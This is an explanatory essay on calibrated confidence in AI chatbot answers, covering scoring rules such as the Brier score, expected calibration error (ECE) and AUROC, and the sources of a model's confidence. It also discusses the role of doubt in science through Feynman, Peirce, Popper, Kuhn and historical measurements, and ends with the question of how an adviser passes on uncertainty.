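# Calibrated Uncertainty in AI Answers and Users' Preference for Confidence

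## Confidence, calibration and the ways to express doubt

AI chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not their answers are right, so users need a way to tell how far to trust them. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right. When a well-calibrated speaker claims to be 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the idea for rain forecasts, and computer scientists now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

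Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many wild tigers India had in 2014. The chatbot could say "India had 2,226 wild tigers" without showing how sure it is. It could add an epistemic marker, which is wording that shows how sure a speaker is. Markers can be weakeners, as in "I'm not sure, but I think around 2,200", or strengtheners, as in "I'm certain it was 2,226". The chatbot could also put a percentage on a claim ("I'm 80% sure there were more than 2,000") or give a range ("between 1,945 and 2,491"). It could refer the user to a source, such as India's national tiger survey of that year, or it could abstain by saying "I don't know."

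The range and the figure of 2,226 come from the real survey, which van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues use as an example in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019). They rank nine ways of expressing doubt by precision. A full probability distribution comes first, with ranges and words such as "probably" further down. A plain statement that doesn't mention doubt is second to last, above an explicit denial that any doubt exists. Citing a source instead lets the reader judge the evidence behind the figure, but doesn't indicate how likely the figure is to be right.

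Every way of expressing doubt has drawbacks. Readers can disagree about how likely "probably" is. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that percentages can suggest more precision than a machine's estimates justify.

In practice, chatbots have tended strongly to answer without expressing doubt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test from November 2025 that asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT said there were several meanings and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as a common one. Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked where the user had seen the letters. Ulmer and colleagues describe a larger test from March 2025, in which the *Columbia Journalism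 Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

### What calibration means

If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%. A fully calibrated forecaster is this accurate at every other probability too, with rain on about a tenth of the 10% days and about half of the 50% days. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes a graph of how often it rained against the forecast probability, on which a well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Experienced weather forecasters come fairly close, according to the evidence Dawid cites.

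The same check works for a chatbot. Suppose it gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%. If 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident by 10. Only a long run of answers can show this, because even a perfectly calibrated chatbot would get about one in five of its 80% answers wrong.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it seems. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning, without checking any information about that day's weather, will be perfectly calibrated in the long run. Dawid also makes this point, and treats calibration as a minimum that people expect of a forecaster rather than proof of a good one.

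### Two calibrated systems, one of them more useful

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, answer the same 100 questions and each get 70 right, so they have the same accuracy, or share of right answers. System A gives a confidence of 70% for every answer. System B gives 95% for 60 of its answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% for the other 40, of which 13 are right.

Both are perfectly calibrated. A's 70% answers are right 70% of the time, while B's 95% answers are right 57 times out of 60 and its 32.5% answers are right 13 times out of 40. But most people would much rather have B. Suppose a user has time to check 40 answers. With B, the user checks the 40 doubtful ones and catches 27 of the 30 errors. A gives every answer the same confidence, so the user has to pick 40 at random and catches 12 of the 30 errors on average.

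B is better at discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because every pair is a tie. B's is about 0.86.

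A system can also have discrimination without calibration. A hypothetical System C gives the same answers as B and sorts them into the same two groups, but attaches 99% to the first group and 80% to the second. Its AUROC is still 0.86, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A user who trusted C's 80% would be badly misled, since only 13 of those 40 answers are right.

A model's confidence can become better at separating right answers from wrong ones while becoming less well calibrated. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini on NQ-Open, a standard set of factual questions. Confidence taken from the wording of the model's ordinary answers had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Asking the model for a number instead raised the AUROC to 0.74 but made calibration worse, with the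 average gap between confidence and accuracy growing from about 25 points to 32. Which method is better depends on whether the user wants to rank answers or to take the stated confidence at face value.

### Scoring stated confidence

The oldest and best known single score that rewards both properties is the Brier score, which a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). In its modern form, the score takes the stated probability p for each answer, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result and averages over all the answers. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

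For System A, the 70 right answers each cost (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the 30 wrong ones each cost 0.7² = 0.49. The total is 6.3 + 14.7 = 21, and dividing by 100 gives 0.21. For System B:

- the 60 answers at 95% cost 57 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95² = 2.85
- the 40 answers at 32.5% cost 13 × 0.675² + 27 × 0.325² = 8.775

The total is 11.625, which gives a score of about 0.116. B therefore gets the better Brier score, as it should. Brier's own version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so its scores are twice as large. In the paper's example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, twice System A's 0.21. The actual forecasts for those occasions scored 0.19.

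Brier was worried about something else too. If forecasters can raise their marks by announcing something other than what they believe, some will, and the marks become worthless. The squared error removes the temptation. Suppose a speaker believes that an answer has a chance q of being right, and states p. The score the speaker should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term in the second line does not depend on p. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q. The overconfident chatbot from earlier, which stated 80% confidence and got 60 answers right, scores 0.28. It would have scored 0.24 if it had stated 60%, and the difference is the penalty term, 0.2².

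Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory and warn that some scores that look sensible lack this property. One of these is the linear score, which equals the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who is 70% sure can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain.

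Papers on AI more often report expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses it as its main measure. The overconfident chatbot has an ECE of 0.20. Here is how the three imaginary systems compare:

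| System | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.116 |
| C | 70 of 100 | 0.214 | 0.86 | 0.207 |

ECE alone cannot distinguish A from B, and it is sensitive to the choice of bins. For example, if a system is right on 40 of 50 answers at 60% confidence and on 30 of 50 at 80%, the error is zero when all 100 answers share one wide bin, because average confidence equals accuracy, but 20 points when they are split into two narrow bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) discuss both weaknesses in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, but their bigger complaint is that developers do not publish calibration figures. In public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found dozens of capability and safety results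 but no calibration scores. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, some years earlier, did include one.

### Chance and missing knowledge

All of these scores treat a 50% probability the same way, whatever the source of the doubt. But there are two different reasons for being unsure. Before someone tosses a coin, the chance of heads is one half and nobody can make a better estimate. Once the coin has landed under the tosser's hand, the probability is still one half, but the result is fixed and lifting the hand would reveal it. van der Bles and colleagues describe this as the difference between what people can't know and what they currently don't know. Uncertainty from chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a survey of the field, links the growing interest in this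 distinction to practical uses of machine learning and the demands of safety.

The border between chance and ignorance is not sharp. Someone who knows that the coin lay heads-up before the toss should put heads at about 51%, so a little of what looked like chance was ignorance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

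Still, the distinction matters to someone reading a chatbot's answer. A 30% chance of rain in Denver tomorrow may be the best estimate anyone has. But if a chatbot is 30% confident in someone's date of birth, the right answer is probably on record somewhere, and the user should look it up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that models abstain when the uncertainty is irreducible, and look things up or train further when it is not. The advice to abstain seems too strong. They have in mind questions that are ambiguous or lack context, where abstaining (or asking the user a question, as with PGGB) makes sense. It doesn't make sense when the uncertainty comes from plain chance, because a probability is still useful to the user, as in a rain forecast.

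### Where a model's confidence comes from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then tune it, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. For models that reason at length before answering, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a different method as dominant, in which the reward depends on whether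 the final answer is correct.

Pretraining is closely related to Brier's problem. The model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and this logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the squared error. A base model that kept giving 70% to continuations that occur 60% of the time would have a higher loss than necessary, and training should correct that. Kalai and colleagues give a short mathematical version of this argument. The argument does not apply to RLHF, where the reward depends on what human raters like and not on whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

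Researchers can use these probabilities to estimate a model's internal confidence, which can differ from the confidence its words convey. On a multiple-choice question, they can read off the probability of the token "B". For longer answers, they multiply the probabilities of the tokens: three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.648. This lowers the scores of long answers, so researchers often correct for length. A harder problem is that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split among them. Commercial developers also usually hide the token probabilities, as Tao and colleagues point out.

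The alternative is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on models of many sizes. Nearly all the base models, even the very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the tuned models were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning on maths problems also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right even when it had only a weak plurality of the 50.

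Generating fifty answers takes fifty times as much computation as generating one, which rules the method out for a lot of everyday use. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, since a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it all fifty times. Tuning can make this worse. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) takes up a finding from earlier research that RLHF may "collapse" the spread of a model's answers. After such a collapse, the model gives consistent answers whether they are right or wrong.

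Users normally see only the text of the answer, not either estimate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its statements of confidence are poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

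## Does doubt drive scientific progress?

The best-known defence of doubt in science is *The Value of Science* (1955), a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the US National Academy of Sciences. Feynman had helped to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and he recalled in 1988 that the bomb made him ask whether there was some evil in science. The talk was his attempt at an answer. He credits science with useful inventions and with the pleasure of understanding the world, but he values the freedom to doubt more than either.

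Feynman doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No scientific statement is absolutely certain, so any of them could contain an error.
2. People find errors only where they are free to look for them.
3. So science can progress only where there is room for doubt.

He calls scientific knowledge a body of statements, "some most unsure, some nearly sure, none absolutely certain". He recalls that early scientists had to fight authority for the right to question. He warns that people who announce that they have the answers and suppress criticism could hold humanity back for a long time.

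In a later lecture, *The Uncertainty of Science* (1963), Feynman defends the first premise more fully. He points out that a law is always a guess, because it covers cases nobody has tried, and that every measurement is inexact. He gives the example of physicists who once believed that a top weighs the same whether or not it is spinning, because their scales showed no difference. According to relativity, the spinning top is very slightly heavier. Feynman doesn't blame them for guessing wrong. A law that covered only the tops they had already weighed would have been useless, so they had to risk being wrong. He compares testing to a sieve whose holes get smaller as instruments improve, until it catches a law that had always passed through.

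In the same lecture, Feynman explains that doubt leads to progress because people who think they already know the answer have no reason to try new ideas. He thinks science advances as fast as people invent new things to test.

The second premise, taken literally, is too strong. Soviet physicists won Nobel Prizes in 1958 and 1962 in a heavily censored country. Soviet biologists did much worse. In 1948 the Communist Party backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed ordinary genetics, and his errors remained official doctrine until the 1960s. The biologists lacked the freedom to question the particular claims that were wrong.

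The argument that progress requires doubt also leaves open how much doubt is needed, about what, and from whom. Even if errors come to light only where somebody is free to look for them, it doesn't follow that everybody should be looking.

### Peirce and Popper

The American philosopher Charles Peirce had defended similar ideas more than half a century earlier. Peirce's fallibilism is the view that any belief about the world, even a well-supported one, could turn out to be false. He estimated that the best-supported truths of science might deserve odds of a million million to one, but no better. He didn't claim absolute certainty for fallibilism itself, either.

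In 1898 Peirce drew a rule from this: "Do not block the way of inquiry." The rule applies to excessive doubt as well as excessive confidence. People block inquiry when they assert that something is absolutely certain, and also when they declare that it can never be known. Peirce's example of excessive doubt was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who had said that the chemical composition of the stars could never be known. Within a few decades of Comte's claim, scientists were working it out from starlight.

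Peirce also considered rulers who settle opinion by force, killing dissenters and burning their books. He granted that in some places this had kept everyone in agreement for centuries. The second premise matters because forced agreement is no evidence that the shared opinion is true.

*Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, a chapter on Peirce's philosophy, describes his early model of inquiry. In this model, a belief is a settled state that guides action. When something surprising upsets a belief, the person begins to doubt, and the doubt drives an inquiry that ends when belief is settled again. Peirce thought that a philosopher who announces a doubt that nothing has provoked is only pretending and has nothing to investigate.

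The philosopher Karl Popper made the search for errors the core of scientific method. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes the claim. Popper concluded that scientists should make bold conjectures and then try hard to refute them, and that a good theory rules out many possible observations. Feynman makes the same point in the 1963 lecture with a made-up theory that planets go round the Sun because they have "oomph". This theory fits any orbit, so no observation can count against it. Under Newton's law of gravity, the force falls with the square of the distance, so even a small wobble in an orbit could show that the law is wrong.

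Feynman, Popper and Peirce disagree about what a law gains by passing tests. Feynman thought it could become nearly sure. Popper denied that it even becomes more probable, and said only that it has stood up well so far. According to *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, Peirce in 1898 thought it as unscientific to call a conclusion probable as to call it certain. In his view, scientists keep a list of "established truths" because testing them further isn't worth the effort for now, and strike them off when experience goes against them. The chapter notes that this fits badly with his earlier model, in which the whole purpose of inquiry is to settle belief.

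Feynman's version seems the best of the three. As he says, knowledge would be of no real value if people could learn from it only what happened yesterday. An engineer who relies on a law needs to know how likely it is to hold in the next case, and a record of past tests can't help with that if it implies nothing about the future. Feynman's is also the only version in which it makes sense to say "I'm 80% sure" of a scientific claim, and therefore for scientists to be well or badly calibrated.

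### Error bars and the charge of the electron

Physicists report their measurements with a margin of error, called an error bar. By the usual convention, the true value should lie within one error bar of the measured value about 68% of the time. Researchers can check this once they have a much better measurement. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked old measurements of several physical constants. With one exception, the error bars had been too narrow, so the physicists were overconfident. The exception was a comparison of two standards of electrical resistance, whose ratio everyone knew ought to be one. Given their error bars, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of falling so close to one.

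Feynman told the most famous story about this kind of bias in *Cargo Cult Science*, his 1974 graduation speech at Caltech. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move between two metal plates, and his answer was slightly too low. Feynman says that each later measurement was a little higher than the last, until the figure settled at the right value. He thinks that experimenters who got a number well above Millikan's looked for reasons it might be wrong, and that those who got a number close to his "didn't look so hard".

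The error was real. APS's *August, 1913*, a short history from the American Physical Society, gives Millikan's stated uncertainty as 0.2%. The modern value is about 0.6% higher than his, or more than three error bars away. But the rest of the story fits the record less well. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values, and these are some of them:

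| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drop | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drop | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
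| 2019 | Value fixed by definition | | 1.6022 |

The values do rise gradually from 1928, but within three years they slightly exceed the modern figure. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), a statistics paper that retells Feynman's story, cites just these three X-ray measurements as the follow-ups. One of the 1936 oil-drop results was even lower than Millikan's. SciPython finds only two experiments outside the oil-drop method that seem tied to Millikan's low value, and the error bar of one includes the modern figure.

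The delay also has a less psychological explanation. Calculating the charge from an oil drop requires the viscosity of air. According to *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, from the US standards institute NIST, Millikan took his figure almost entirely from one of his students, who had made a subtle mistake. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same figure would have got the same wrong answer, however honest they were. The correction came from a different method. Physicists used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in crystals, worked out from this how many atoms are in a standard quantity of matter, and divided the total charge on that many electrons by their number. When they recalculated Millikan's result with the right viscosity, the two methods agreed.

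Physicists also had a good reason to trust the old figure. The AIP (American Institute of Physics) points out that it gave the right answer when Niels Bohr used it in his new theory of the hydrogen atom. Still, an experimenter who got a high value in 1920 and talked himself out of it would have left no trace in the table, so the published record can't rule out that this happened.

Jeng gives a better example of the bias Feynman had in mind. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02 ± 0.10. The right value is about 2. Around the same time, the physicist Samuel Barnett got 2.0 and 2.3 in two independent sets of experiments. After hearing about Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

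### Measuring without looking at the answer

One remedy for this is blind analysis, which Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines as making a measurement without looking at the answer. In an early example from the 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result depended on an angle in the apparatus, so he asked his machinist to choose one around 340 degrees. He measured the angle exactly only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. Particle physicists now often have a computer add a secret number to the result and subtract it once they have settled all their corrections.

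Blinding can make an apparent discovery disappear. Jeng describes how William Fairbank's group measured the charge on small metal spheres and found −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the charge of the electron. This was excellent evidence for free quarks, which in theory have a charge of one third or two thirds. But other groups couldn't find any, and the calculations were so complicated that the group's hopes could have influenced the results. The group added a random offset to the data and recalculated the charges without knowing its value. The new results were +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted no major theory. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* credits the physicist Luis Alvarez with suggesting the offset and reports that the group never published on free quarks again.

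Blind analysis has drawbacks. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) acknowledges that it usually takes longer. In *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, Golub (2023) argues that physicists mostly don't need it. He looks at graphs in which the accepted value of a quantity stays the same for years and then jumps. The jumps coincide with big improvements in accuracy, so new techniques probably caused them, and bias isn't needed to explain them. Much the same happened with the electron's charge. Golub also worries that experimenters who can't see their results will miss faults in the equipment.

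One of Golub's examples seems to count against him. The physicist Burton Richter was looking for a rare decay of a particle called the pion. An earlier experiment had put the rate below one in a million, so his team concentrated on removing background noise. Then they heard that a group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand. Richter changed a setting and found the signal at once. He said they could have seen it on the first day. The team missed the signal because they trusted an earlier number that was wrong, although Golub blames blinding.

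### The case for stubbornness

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that scientists doubt much less than Popper wanted them to, and that science is better for it. He argued this in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", a paper he presented in 1961. As Schindler explains in *Normal Science*, Kuhn thought that most scientists spend most of their time working within a paradigm, which is a shared theory together with its methods and model solutions. Kuhn compares this work to a jigsaw puzzle, which nobody would spend hours on without believing that the pieces fit together.

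Kuhn's main argument is that every theory disagrees with some observations, so if scientists dropped a theory at the first misfit, they would have to drop all of them. For example, the Moon's orbit didn't seem to fit Newton's law of gravity, and some scientists proposed changing the law. In 1750, about 60 years after Newton published the law, a solution appeared that left it unchanged. Copernicus's system implied that nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year as the Earth goes round the Sun, but nobody observed this until 1838, 295 years after he proposed it.

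Popper replied that the kind of scientist Kuhn described "has been badly taught", and called the attitude a danger to civilization. But in the same essay he allowed that science needs some dogmatism, because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. Kuhn also shifted his position. Schindler reports that he later refused to let anyone reprint the paper, and would attend a 1965 debate with Popper only if the organisers took "dogma" out of the title. Schindler argues that "dogma" was always the wrong word, since scientists stick with a paradigm because it has solved problems and they have nothing better, and they switch when something better comes along.

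On this reading, Kuhn's scientists are "nearly sure" in Feynman's sense, and their confidence is justified. The remaining challenge is that scientists have limited time. Even if they are free to question everything, they can't investigate everything, and Kuhn thought that a scientist who stopped at every anomaly would seldom get anything significant done. He also thought that committed work is a good way to find a theory's faults, because only someone who has calculated exactly what the theory predicts will notice a small discrepancy.

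Scientists don't always earn their confidence this way. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) says that general relativity became a standard part of physics because elite physicists endorsed it. They turned out to be right. In the 1990s most cosmologists agreed that the universe was expanding at what amounts to escape speed, but observations at the end of the decade showed they were wrong.

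Even well-founded agreement can come too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer models of research communities. In a simple version, doctors choose between an old treatment that cures 50% of patients and a new one that might be better or worse. Suppose the new one cures 55%. If doctors try it on ten patients, there is about a 26% chance that it cures four or fewer. A doctor who sees this result will probably go back to the old treatment. If every doctor sees it, they may all go back, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

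In 2007, Zollman found that communities in which everyone shared results with everyone else reached agreement faster than communities in which each researcher heard from only a few others, but they were wrong more often. In 2010 he found that strong initial opinions could also protect a good idea. His historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers gave up after a large 1954 study of stomach tissue found no bacteria. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize.

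Zollman's result has limits. When his simulated researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they failed to agree on the truth. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that sharing less helps mainly when the problem is hard, for example when the two treatments work almost equally well and the studies are small.

In the models, a community of perfectly reasonable doctors can still drop the better treatment together, which suggests that progress requires more than each scientist having the right amount of doubt. The community also needs stubbornness about which ideas to test, but researchers can be stubborn without exaggerating the odds. A researcher can say that an idea has a 20% chance of being right and work on it anyway, because it would matter a lot if it were true and few others are testing it.

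### Neptune and Vulcan

Two episodes in astronomy show how hard it is to know when to keep a theory that observations seem to contradict. By the 1840s, Uranus was clearly straying from the path astronomers had calculated with Newton's law of gravity. Some of them, including Britain's Astronomer Royal, George Airy, wondered whether the law failed at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the law and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier calculated where it should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune the same night, within a degree of the predicted position.

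In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He calculated that the pull of the known planets explained all but 38 of these, and later calculations raised the unexplained part to 43. He again proposed an unseen body, this time between Mercury and the Sun. A French doctor reported seeing a planet cross the Sun's face, Le Verrier believed him, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. They searched for decades, often during eclipses. Two Americans announced sightings in 1878, but nobody could confirm them. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

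The same astronomer used the same reasoning both times, so neither trusting Newton nor doubting him would have been right in both cases. Doubting Newton wasn't enough to solve the Mercury problem. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. This fitted Mercury's orbit, but within ten years calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled it out. Astronomers had good reason to keep Newton's law until they had a better theory.

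Le Verrier's proposal was reasonable in 1859, and it was also easy to test. The mistake would have been to stay equally confident as the searches failed. Suppose that an astronomer starts out 80% sure that Vulcan exists, and that each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it does. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the searches as independent. After one failed search, the probability that Vulcan exists is

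(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.62

It falls to 39% after the second failure and 20% after the third. An astronomer who started with strong confidence in Newton's theory would have come to doubt that Vulcan existed just by counting the failures.

### What doubters have to trust

In the notes that became *On Certainty*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that someone who tried to doubt everything would not get as far as doubting anything. To test one claim, a person has to rely on other claims, such as that the instruments work and the written records are genuine. Wittgenstein compared these to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put for the door to turn.

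To correct Millikan's figure for the charge of the electron, for example, physicists had to trust their X-ray measurements of crystals and the equation that links the charge to the number of atoms. If they had doubted all of these equally, they would have learned nothing from the disagreement between the two methods. Because they trusted the X-ray value, they could find the error in the value Millikan had used for the viscosity of air.

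This is a point about the order in which people question things, not an objection to the first premise. People can't question everything at once, though they may be able to question any given thing at some time. Wittgenstein compared the claims that people take for granted to a riverbed, which can shift over the years. One of his examples, from around 1950, was that nobody had ever been to the Moon. He considered this quite certain and thought it impossible to get there, but people first landed on the Moon in 1969, the same year his notes were published.

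### Doubt for sale

Doubt can also hold knowledge back. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by publishing a statement in hundreds of newspapers in January 1954, saying there was no proof and promising to pay for more research. The strategy was summed up in a 1969 industry memo as "Doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway show that some of the scientists who helped the tobacco industry, including the physicist Frederick Seitz, later disputed the evidence for global warming.

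The tobacco companies could have quoted Feynman's first premise, since nobody had proved beyond all possible doubt that smoking causes cancer. But the premise applies equally to the claim that smoking is safe, so it gives no reason to prefer either claim. Only the evidence can do that, and it heavily favored the claim that smoking causes cancer. Remaining doubt also doesn't settle whether to act, because that depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake would be (philosophers call this inductive risk).

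Feynman would not have accepted the companies' kind of doubt. In *Cargo Cult Science*, he asks scientists to report everything that might make their own results invalid, and to publish whichever way an experiment comes out. He criticizes a cigarette company for advertising low nicotine without mentioning the tar. The industry demanded far more checks on results it disliked than on results it liked. In Feynman's account, Millikan's successors did the same unintentionally. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a similar unintentional bias in experimenters who search for bugs when their result disagrees with the accepted one, then stop when the disagreement goes away, whether or not they have found all the bugs.

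In the 1963 lecture, Feynman says that scientists don't care about a person's motives for proposing an idea because they can test it. That is good advice for people who can run the test, but most newspaper readers in 1954 couldn't, so it was useful for them to know who was paying. A paid critic may still be right, but the public is likely to hear only the evidence that suits the client. Some scientists respond to such campaigns by playing down their own doubts, though it takes experiments to find out whether admitting doubt reduces public trust.

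### How much doubt the argument supports

Feynman's argument survives these objections if "room for doubt" means that anyone may challenge a claim and that scientists will revise it when the evidence goes against it. The argument doesn't support doubting every claim equally, because the right amount of doubt depends on the evidence. As Peirce saw, a claim can be uncertain in principle and still deserve very high confidence.

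A physicist who followed this advice in 1932 would have doubted some parts of Millikan's experiment more than others. It had given very strong evidence that electric charge comes in whole units, and there was little reason to question that. There was more reason to question his figure for the size of the unit, because the newest X-ray result was higher by several times his error bar. Probably few people were worrying about the viscosity of air, but it would have been well worth measuring again.

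## What an unsure adviser should say

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may act on the answer within minutes and, unlike a physicist who can repeat a doubtful measurement, usually can't check it by experiment. So an adviser has to decide how much doubt to pass on, a problem that someone investigating alone doesn't have. Philosophers of science argued about this in the 1950s, with scientists in mind as the advisers.

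### Who should weigh the cost of a mistake?

In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't keep ethics out of their work. Scientists accept hypotheses, but evidence never proves one completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement. Rudner illustrated this problem, known as inductive risk, by comparing the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Anyone would want much better evidence for the claim about the drug.

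Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it, rather than accept or reject it themselves. His main reason was that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and a mistake does far more harm in some than in others. A scientist who chose a single standard of evidence would choose the wrong one for many people who use the result.

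Rudner had already considered this answer in his 1953 paper. He argued that a scientist who announces that a hypothesis has a probability of 80% is accepting another hypothesis, that 80% is the right figure. The evidence for that is incomplete too, so the scientist still has to decide when it is good enough. A follower of Jeffrey can reply that being 80% sure is just a state of mind and doesn't require any further claim about probabilities. This seems right for a private belief but is less convincing for a published figure, which somebody estimated by a method they chose and could have estimated more carefully.

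Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000, using studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer. She pointed out that scientists make choices that risk error long before they reach a conclusion. Between 1978 and 1990, experts examined the same slides of rat livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as cancer will miss fewer real tumours but raise more false alarms. Any final probability depends on these choices, and the reader can't undo them.

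Douglas also argued that values may help people decide how much evidence is enough, but can't replace evidence. The high cost of banning a chemical may be a reason to study it more carefully first, but it isn't evidence that the chemical is safe.

### An 80% answer about a drug dose

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the usual dose of a drug, and the chatbot's internal confidence in "5 mg" is 80%. On Rudner's view, the chatbot shouldn't present 5 mg as the answer, because a one-in-five chance of error is far too high when a wrong dose could kill someone, though it would be acceptable in a pub quiz. On Jeffrey's view, the chatbot should tell everyone who asks that it is 80% sure of 5 mg. A nurse about to give the drug will then look the dose up, while a novelist checking a detail might not.

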